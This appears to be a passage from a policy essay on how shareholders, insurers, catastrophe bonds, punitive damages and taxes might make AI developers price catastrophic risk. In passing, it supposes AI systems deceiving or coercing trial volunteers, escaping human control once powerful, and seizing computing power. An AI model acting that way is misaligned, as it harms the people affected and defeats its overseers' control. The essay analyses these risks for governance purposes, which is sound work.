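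Investors also discount distant harm heavily. In 2023, an index fund that owned 1% of the world economy would have paid up to $809 million to bring about $1 trillion of benefits in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2% a year, but no more than $2 million at 7%. Discounting matters less for an AI disaster that could happen next year.

The fund's manager gains much less than its investors do. In the example, better security leaves the diversified fund $35 million a year better off, raising its value by about $350 million at a 10% discount rate. A manager charging a 0.05% fee would earn another $175,000 a year. That would hardly pay for the staff to study one developer's security, let alone a public fight with its board.

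Asset managers may also have more to gain from AI's growth. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that a BlackRock executive called the data-center boom a "generational" opportunity for the company, which manages more than $15 trillion.

Another difficulty is that a manager runs many funds and owes a legal duty to the investors in each. Tallarita looked at the twenty index funds with the largest holdings in Exxon Mobil among those run by the Big Three (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds). Many of those twenty would probably lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the stock market as a whole.

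The same conflict would arise over AI. In the example, the developer makes up 1.4% of the value of all listed companies. Better security would benefit a fund with 1.4% of its money in the developer, but any fund with more than about 1.6% would lose money. A technology fund could easily have 5%. With $100 billion invested, it would lose about $16 million a year from a precaution that benefited the manager's broader funds.

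Company directors also face a conflict, because corporate law has a strong "single firm focus" (Kahan and Rock 2023). Directors of an ordinary company who gave up its profits to protect airlines and banks might be sued by shareholders who owned no other stocks. Anthropic's directors have more freedom, because the company's legal form requires them to consider the people its conduct affects.

Kahan and Rock also warn that competitors may cancel the benefit. If one AI developer slows down and a less careful rival takes its customers, the fund loses profit without reducing its risk. It might recover some of that profit if it also owns shares in the rival, but it can't if the rival is unlisted or belongs to a foreign government.

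Index funds have influence over only some companies. Tallarita examined 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies and estimated that insiders held more than 5% of the shares in companies making up two-thirds of the group's value. Among those outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, insiders held more than 20% of the shares in companies making up 94% of the value. Tallarita worries that people who expect index funds to solve the problem will be less willing to support regulation.

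### Index funds and carbon emissions

The evidence on carbon emissions is more encouraging than Tallarita's argument suggests. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2020) covers about 8,000 companies. The Big Three were more likely to meet the chief executives of companies with high emissions, and when they owned more of a company, its emissions tended to fall.

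Fund managers might have bought more shares in companies that were already becoming cleaner. To check this, the researchers used ownership changes caused by companies joining the Russell 1000 or Russell 2000, two stock indexes based on company size. Index funds have to buy or sell when a company joins or leaves an index, whatever they think of the company's emissions. The results supported the original finding.

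However, these findings do not prove that the managers were protecting their portfolios. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the managers may instead have wanted to attract clients who cared about the climate. In *From Passive Owners to Planet Savers?*, Baines and Hager (2022) found that the Big Three opposed shareholder resolutions at the largest carbon producers much more often than they supported them. The two studies are compatible if the managers got results in private meetings, but outsiders can't easily check what the managers asked for there.

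American asset managers have since become much less willing to press companies. BlackRock supported over 40% of environmental and social resolutions in 2021 and under 2% in 2025, according to *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). European managers have changed less. *Sustainability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that average support for the resolutions it counts as significant was 91% among 18 European managers and 31% among 20 American ones.

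Lawsuits give large shareholders one reason to be cautious about pressuring companies. A group of states accuses the Big Three of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed antitrust claims by 13 of the states to proceed, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, but BlackRock and State Street did not. Vanguard also promised not to oppose directors or threaten to sell shares in order to change a company's environmental or social conduct.

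The coal case could affect AI because a diversified owner would want all developers to slow down together. If pressing several coal companies to produce less can break antitrust law, pressing several AI companies to release fewer models might too. Asking each AI company for better security would carry less legal risk, since it need not reduce what the company sells.

### Selling the shares

If an investor who worries about safety sells their shares to one who doesn't, the company ends up with less cautious owners. Selling can still put pressure on the company if it raises the cost of capital enough.

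*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much a company's share price falls when some investors avoid it. The effect depends on how much of the market's wealth those investors hold, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Other investors will buy the unwanted shares at only a tiny discount, because a large portfolio of them behaves much like the rest of the market.

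Divestment by socially conscious investors raises a company's cost of capital by an estimated 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. If investors avoided AI developers to the same extent, the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale would have cost it about $3.6 million more a year. The estimate rises only to 8 basis points using a trade group's much higher count of socially conscious investors, Berk says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. For Anthropic, that would be about $65 million a year. These investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

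Berk and van Binsbergen also found that a company's share price hardly changed when it joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible companies. Other research suggests a much larger effect. In one study, managers of highly polluting companies believed that their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to that of cleaner companies between 2016 and 2021. On $81.3 billion, that would be $2.1 billion a year. The managers may have been wrong, or may have been thinking of future carbon rules as well as investors' objections, but they probably based their spending plans on what they believed.

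If selling shares does raise a company's cost of capital, it could make the company more dangerous. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) measured how companies' emissions change with their cost of capital. Clean companies, such as insurers, barely respond because they have little pollution to cut, but dirty companies pollute more per dollar of sales when their cost of capital rises. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, each extra percentage point is associated with 6.2 more tonnes of carbon per $1 million of sales. For Martin Marietta, a building materials maker that emits about 1,000 tonnes per $1 million, that would be a 0.6% increase.

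Hartzmark and Shue explain that expensive capital makes quick profits more attractive, such as those from running an old factory rather than building a cleaner one that costs more now and pays off later. Among polluting companies, those with the most debt increased their emissions the most after bad news for their industry.

The same could happen with safety testing. Suppose a developer can launch a model after a year and earn $10 billion, or test it for another year and earn $12 billion. At a 10% cost of capital, the tested model is worth $9.9 billion today and the earlier launch $9.1 billion. At 25%, the tested model is worth $7.7 billion and the earlier launch $8 billion, so the developer would skip the extra testing.

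A higher cost of capital would also leave a developer with less money for computers, which might slow its progress. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that their objection does not apply to investors who want to shrink a dirty industry. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might therefore accept somewhat less careful companies in exchange for a slower industry. But selling shares would slow the industry only if it affected most developers, and the evidence that it makes much difference to any of them is weak.

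Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares and use their votes, or fund worthwhile projects that would not otherwise go ahead. A safety laboratory that cannot promise a normal profit would be one such project. Refusing to fund a profitable AI developer would achieve much less, because other investors are usually ready to provide the money instead.

### Voting against the managers

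In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the twelve seats on the oil company's board. It had argued that Exxon earned poor returns and had no convincing plan for a fall in demand for oil. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for at least some of its candidates. A small investor can therefore defeat a giant company's managers if it persuades the large funds to vote with it.

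But Exxon had just lost $22 billion in a year, so the funds could support the campaign purely to improve their return on Exxon itself. An AI developer with fast-growing sales would be a harder target.

The change in Exxon's conduct was also limited. The company promised in 2022 to bring net emissions from its own operations to zero by 2050, but left out emissions from the fuel its customers burn. The next year it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large oil producer, for about $60 billion.

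A similar campaign would have less support now. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* says the three managers own about 20% of the American stock market. Vanguard backed 8.6% of dissident shareholders' board candidates, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. Vanguard's settlement still allows it to press companies about corporate governance, so a campaigner might do better to present AI safety as a question of whether directors understand the risks to their company.

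Shareholders can also propose resolutions for the annual meeting, though most are not binding. Investors submitted about 789 in the United States in 2026, down from 951 the year before, and only about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

AI resolutions have done no better. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* counts eight at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart, and the one at IBM won 2.4% of the vote. Meta's shareholders rejected all ten resolutions on their ballot, including one on the use of data for AI (Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*). At Microsoft, over 26% of the vote in 2025 supported a request for a report on how effectively the company stops customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights.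 The request's supporters will try again on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

Even if these resolutions had passed, they might have changed little, since many ask only for information. Investors in Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, for example, wanted a report on how the companies would keep their climate promises as AI used more energy (Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026)). A resolution asking a developer to publish every loss of control during testing would be more useful.

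Vote counts miss some of shareholders' influence. Condon reports that in 2018 investors withdrew 12 of 20 climate resolutions before the vote because the companies' boards had conceded.

Getting a resolution onto the ballot has also become less certain. Companies used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, whether they could leave one out, but the staff largely stopped reviewing these requests for 2026. None of the seven resolutions that Amazon wanted to exclude reached a vote that year, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. In 2025, when the staff still reviewed such requests, four of twelve did. The SEC now plans to end federal oversight of shareholder resolutions, although Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to propose them through 2027, according to Holloway's (2026) *Microsoft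 to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

### Who controls the AI companies

At several leading developers, outside shareholders would lose even if they all voted the same way.

| Company | Who has control | Financial interest in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; the founders hold 50.1% of other votes | None from the trust's shares or the founders' special share; the founders also own ordinary shares |
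| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes | Large personal shareholdings |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes | About 13% of the company |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | About a quarter of the company after its 2025 reorganization |

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help it balance profit against its public purpose. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their special class of shares lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders could therefore defeat a resolution on these matters even if every other shareholder supported it.

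Because its trustees and founders hold control, Anthropic's shareholders cannot force it to move faster or be more cautious. An index fund could not force the company to run longer safety tests, and a hedge fund that wanted an earlier launch could not replace the directors who delayed it. A hostile buyer could not take over the company after its share price fell, as GAF tried to do to Union Carbide after Bhopal. The arrangement makes Anthropic safer if the trustees and founders are more careful than ordinary investors, but if they are less careful, shareholders cannot correct them by voting.

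Delaware law gives investors in a public benefit corporation, Anthropic's legal form, another way to object. Shareholders in a listed one can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But judges generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The same deference would apply whether a shareholder thought Anthropic was too slow or reckless.

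The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. A resolution to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31% of the vote in June 2026, but would have won an estimated 96% without the ten-vote shares (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026)).

A founder in this position is nearly the opposite of Condon's diversified owner. Most of Zuckerberg's wealth is in one company, so he would bear about 13% of the cost of a precaution at Meta but gain little from the protection it gave airlines and banks. He can also ignore investors for a long time. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. He laid off 11,000 employees that November but kept spending heavily on the project. He could also keep funding an expensive safety program despite investors' objections, if he wanted to.

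OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the business, and its purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a large stake in the business, so it has more money for its charitable work when the business rises in value.

The nonprofit's directors used their power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. Investors wanted Altman back but had no vote. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors could not run the company without them. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which the dismissal put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

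## Could insurance, bonds or new liability rules put the risk into prices?

An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster has a reason to study the danger and charge careless developers more, whether or not shareholders care. But in 2026 insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk. In January the organization that drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). Most older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI".

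It is unclear how many insurers use the new clauses. One of the people who wrote them said he didn't know, although insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

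Insurers are retreating more because they worry about many claims arriving together than because of past losses. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could let through thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few claims so far, and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

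Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had already not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy the cover that insurers are reluctant to sell. The developer would pay a yearly premium, and the insurer would pay victims once the developer was legally liable. Victims would still have to prove their case, so the insurance would do nothing about harm that never leads to a successful claim.

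Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that a law requiring AI developers to carry insurance should apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to named catastrophes, but should require at least $2 billion of cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and the law would forbid some of these exclusions. Trout argues that a broader law requiring $100 million of cover for every kind of AI accident would achieve much less, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes if they could and learn what to charge from small claims as they came in.

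The law would also have to stop developers from using a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its own parent, because a developer that insured itself this way would face no outside scrutiny. Google's parent and Microsoft both have captives.

Besides charging premiums, an insurer can influence a developer by inspecting the company or refusing cover until it changes its practices. For example, insurers that cover hacking often require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. An AI insurer could require defenses against hidden instructions that make a model misbehave.

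But insurers may not have enough money. Those Trout spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Trout expects that nobody would sell more than about $500 million. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in this case the AI developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), which Trout co-wrote, proposes that the mutual enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force ordinary insurers to cover them jointly.

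A single insurer has an advantage over competing insurers, which may cut prices to win customers. Competing insurers also have less reason to pay for safety research if a rival can then offer the safer customer a lower premium.

Even a well-designed scheme would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover for property damage and liability, and that all American insurers in that business together have around $1.1 trillion of spare capital. The trillion-dollar developer in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster, so a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million a year. Security that halved the risk would cost the developer $5 billion and save it $10 million a year in premiums.

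Trout accepts that adding $20 billion of cover would do little to make the largest developers bear more of their risk, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep that much cash ready for an accident. The case for compulsory insurance is that inspectors with money at stake would correct founders' overconfidence and pay for research that benefits every developer. This is plausible, but depends on what the inspectors can see and whether the developer has to act on their advice.

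Insurance can also make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A developer with $2 billion of cover and no excess to pay would lose less from a $1 billion accident than it would without insurance. It would still lose everything in a $20 trillion accident, so the cover would hardly change its incentive to avoid a catastrophe. Making the developer pay the first part of any claim would restore some of its caution about smaller accidents.

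A wider insurance market might also increase risk by encouraging people to use more AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help such a market develop because it would encourage AI use.

### How America insures nuclear reactors

In the 1950s insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations, and companies would not build them without full cover. So in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government promised $500 million on top of $60 million from private insurers. The industry has since taken over the government's part.

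| Source of money | Who pays | Most it would pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own policy | Insurers | $500 million |
| Industry fund | Owners of all large reactors | About $165.9 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total |
| Further compensation | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay into the industry fund only after an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Each owes at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so the fund could take more than six years to fill.

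The scheme makes it easier for victims to claim. After a sufficiently serious accident, the companies give up most of their legal defenses, and victims don't need to show that anyone was careless. The policy covers whoever was responsible, including the reactor's suppliers. In return, the law caps what the companies owe at the amounts in the first two rows of the table. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and no accident has ever required money from the industry fund.

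The plant's own policy gives its owner a direct reason to be careful. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which sells these policies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on its findings. Owners owe the industry fund the same amount for each reactor, however well it is run, but the fund gives them a reason to watch each other, as they do through the inspections they set up after Three Mile Island.

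The two sources together provide about $16.3 billion. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear disaster at about ¥23 trillion ($160 billion), including cleanup and compensation. If an American accident cost that much, the companies would owe about a tenth of it unless Congress charged them more.

The limit on nuclear operators' liability is hard to value. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Economists differed by about a factor of ten on reactors that had been running for decades, so the first premiums for AI catastrophes will be very uncertain.

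AI would also be harder to insure this way because there are far fewer developers than reactors to share the cost, and models can change much faster than reactors.

### Making other AI companies pay

Friedman would extend the idea of the industry fund to AI without fixing a limit in advance. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Similarly, when an insurer fails, American states already make other insurers cover its customers' claims.

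Each company's share of the bill would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure how big a company is rather than how careful it is, so it could lower its bill by shrinking but not by spending more on security.

To limit moral hazard, the developer at fault would normally have to run out of money before the others paid anything. This would keep its own incentive as strong as it is now, but no stronger. Suppose the trillion-dollar developer has four rivals, each also worth $1 trillion. If it owed $10 trillion after a disaster, all five companies would lose their $1 trillion. Better security would still save its own shareholders only $0.5 billion a year, but would save its rivals' shareholders a total of $2 billion a year.

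The rivals would therefore want the developer to be more careful. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, agree on safety standards and share tools for controlling AI systems, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. In the example, the shutdown system would save the rivals $3 billion a year and the developer nothing. The rivals might offer to pay for part of the system, but it would cost $5 billion, which is more than all five companies together would gain.

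The rivals might also be unable to pay. An AI disaster large enough to ruin one developer would probably lower the value of the others, as customers left and governments restricted their products. Bank regulators had the same difficulty collecting from shareholders during the Depression.

### Catastrophe bonds

Bond investors have more money than insurers, and some already take on hurricane and earthquake risk by buying catastrophe bonds. They lose their money if a defined disaster happens and receive high interest if it does not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds.

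Suppose investors buy $100 million of these bonds. A separate company keeps their money in safe assets, so it is there even if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer pays them a coupon, or yearly interest, which the proposal calculates as:

coupon = expected yearly loss + risk multiple × expected yearly loss

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which is higher than usual because the danger is new. The developer would then pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of protection.

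An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay more on their bonds. If the best-rated company paid 10% a year and the worst-rated paid 14%, the worst-rated would pay an extra $4 million a year on a $100 million bond, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

AI Frontiers expects that five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 4% of the damage from a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina. The bonds could still be a useful public measure of danger if people could work out how much of the price reflected expected losses. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% plus a risk premium of five times that, or an expected loss of 4% plus a premium of twice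 that.

Investors would also want a high return because a disaster that caused losses on the bonds would probably make AI shares fall sharply too. A hurricane in Florida, by contrast, has little effect on most shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could sell technology shares short, so that a fall in the shares would offset their losses on the bonds. They would then face the usual difficulties of short selling.

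The bond must also define the disaster precisely, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

| What triggers payment | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Shows who was responsible | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of a set amount of computing power | Fast | The event may happen without a disaster, or a disaster without the event |
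| Total losses from AI across the industry | Avoids arguments over which company was to blame | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a measurable trigger can prevent or delay a payout. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds did not pay because too few of the deaths were in other countries. They paid about $196 million for the coronavirus in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

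In a related proposal for "AI risk bonds", each developer would define its own trigger, because nobody can list in advance everything an AI system might do. Auditors would rate the developer and its terms, and investors would demand more interest if they thought either was poor. The proposal covers failures of today's models rather than extinction.

Investors could help expose a vague trigger, since they would not know what they were risking. But they would welcome a clear trigger that was almost never met, because they would keep their money. A developer could therefore issue a cheap bond that gave victims hardly any protection. Someone who represents the victims, such as a regulator, would have to set the trigger.

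### Estimating losses that have never happened

Insurers and bond investors need to know how likely a disaster is and how much it would cost. They usually count past disasters, which gives an estimate of zero for an AI catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing detailed stories about disasters that have not happened and asking insurance experts to price them.

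The American government already does part of this for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. With those details, insurers could work out which of the buildings and workers they covered were in the affected area.

For AI, the process would go as follows:

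1. An agency writes a story in which an AI system causes or assists a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people.
2. A separate group of experts estimates the story's yearly probability and its cost.
3. The experts also revise their estimates as real accidents happen.
4. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story, and writes another one.

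The separation matters because people who invent a disaster scenario may find it too convincing. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, because the writers have to explain each step between the model and the harm.

The total is then:

expected yearly loss = the sum, over all stories, of (yearly probability × cost)

Suppose the experts put the annual probability of a $200 billion power-grid attack at 0.5%, and that of a $10 trillion engineered epidemic at 0.05%. The expected losses are $1 billion and $5 billion a year, for a total of $6 billion. If the epidemic were ten times less likely, the total would be $1.5 billion. In the terrorism exercise, experts mainly had to estimate costs, which they can do by counting people and buildings. No similar method exists for estimating the probability that someone will use an AI model to start an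 epidemic.

The stories also must not overlap, because a hundred versions of the same subway attack would add that attack to the total a hundred times unless the experts divided its probability among them. Even then, the total leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of.

Even so, a rough estimate may be much better than none. Trout reviewed insurers' records and found that they had priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well, although these risks were uncertain. But insurers suffered ruinous losses from disasters they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long business closures during the coronavirus pandemic. A scenario describing an AI disaster could help an insurer avoid that kind of surprise even if its estimated probability were wrong.

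Insurers may still be unable to tell which developer is more dangerous. They usually aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims, so an 8% premium would suit a disaster with a yearly probability of 3–5%. If the real probability is 0.1%, most of the premium reflects the insurer's uncertainty, and a developer that halved its risk might not get a discount. Trout replies that a crude premium based on a company's size and the uses of its models would still make risky activity more expensive. That would discourage companies from doing too much of it but wouldn't encourage them to do it more carefully.

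### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could also make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe after a smaller accident, while it still has money. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a developer had risked a disaster too large to insure. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug, cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The victims could sue for their injuries, and the punitive damages would reflect the much greater harm that such a system might have done.

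In simplified form, the award would be:

punitive damages = expected harm that the developer could not pay for ÷ probability of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit

In the $20 trillion disaster, the trillion-dollar developer could pay at most $1 trillion, leaving $19 trillion unpaid. With a yearly probability of 0.1%, the expected unpaid harm is $19 billion a year. If a smaller accident that exposes the same weakness has a 10% chance of happening each year, the award for it should be $190 billion, so that the developer expects to pay $19 billion a year. If investors demanded a 10% return, the developer's shares would then lose about a fifth of their value, compared with about 1% without the award.

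The method stops working when the award exceeds what the company is worth. If the chance of a smaller accident were only 1%, the award would have to be $1.9 trillion. Extinction would require far larger awards. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. Even with a 10% chance of a smaller accident first, a trillion-dollar company could pay the required award only if its yearly chance of causing extinction was below about one in 800,000. Some dangers might not cause a smaller accident first.

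American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face did $10 million of damage, this limit would usually keep punitive damages below $100 million. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

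Large awards would also give developers a stronger reason to hide near misses. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public even without the threat of such awards. The proposal would therefore need compulsory reporting of near misses and protection for employees who disclose them.

### Premiums as a tax

Nobody could collect on an insurance policy after extinction, but a developer would pay the premiums beforehand. Trout suggests that the government could insure against disasters too large for private companies and charge developers according to their risk. For extinction, this would be a Pigouvian tax, which charges an activity for the harm it does to others. The government could spend the money on safety.

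The table uses the two precautions from the earlier example, each costing $5 billion a year. It assumes that whoever sets the premium, award or tax knows the true risk, and that the tax equals the expected harm the developer could not pay for.

| Rule | Yearly saving from better security | Yearly saving from the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability alone | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $0.51 billion | Nothing |
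| Shared liability with four equal rivals | $0.5 billion for the developer, $2 billion for rivals | Nothing for the developer, $3 billion for rivals |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| Tax on expected harm | $10 billion | $16 billion |

Only punitive damages and the tax make the precautions worth buying. Unlike punitive damages, the tax doesn't depend on an accident or a lawsuit. Its cost to shareholders is certain, so investors would include it in the share price like any other expense.

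The reply that premiums work without a payout is therefore correct in principle, but the tax is hard to set. At $10 million per life, a developer with a one in ten million chance of causing extinction each year would owe $8 billion a year. At one in a million it would owe $80 billion, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. At one in ten thousand it would owe $8 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Experts' estimates of the probability differ by much more than the thousandfold range in these examples.

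Private insurers could not help find the right level for the tax. An insurer would sell cover against extinction at any price, because it would never have to pay a claim, and competition would push the premium towards zero. A government that set the tax too low would not lose money in an extinction either, so it would lack an insurer's usual reason to be careful, and developers would lobby it to reduce the tax. Trout mentions prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as a possible aid, but no one could collect on a bet that extinction would happen.

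A better approach might be to charge for disasters that people would survive. Trout expects precautions against these to reduce the risk of extinction too, where the two have related causes. This seems likely to work for weak security, which could let criminals steal a model and use it for a small attack or a huge one. It is less likely to work for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape human control, because that danger might not cause any smaller disasters to charge for.

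The tax would also have to fall when a developer became safer. Trout cites the American oil spill fund, which charges a fixed amount per barrel, as a scheme that gives companies no reason to be careful. A flat tax on computing power would similarly encourage developers to build less but not to build more safely.

### Moving abroad

Developers might move to another country if one charged them for these risks. Oil shipping faced a similar problem after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when Congress required the owners of ships entering American waters to prove they could pay for a spill. The established insurers refused to provide the guarantees, and shipowners warned that oil deliveries might stop. New specialist insurers entered the market before the December 1994 deadline for tankers, and deliveries continued.

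Congress had applied the rule to ships that used American ports, wherever their owners were based. A government could likewise make insurance or a tax a condition of selling AI in its market. A developer would then gain little by moving its headquarters unless it was willing to give up its customers there. A larger charge would do more to change a developer's conduct, but it would also give the developer more reason to leave the market. A $160 million premium would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a $19 billion tax would be more than a quarter of it.

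An AI model can cross a border as a file, so a foreign developer could publish a dangerous one for anyone to download and might have no American sales to tax and no American assets for a court to seize. American law can reach nuclear power stations and tankers more easily, because a power station cannot serve American customers from the other side of the world and a tanker has to arrive at a port.
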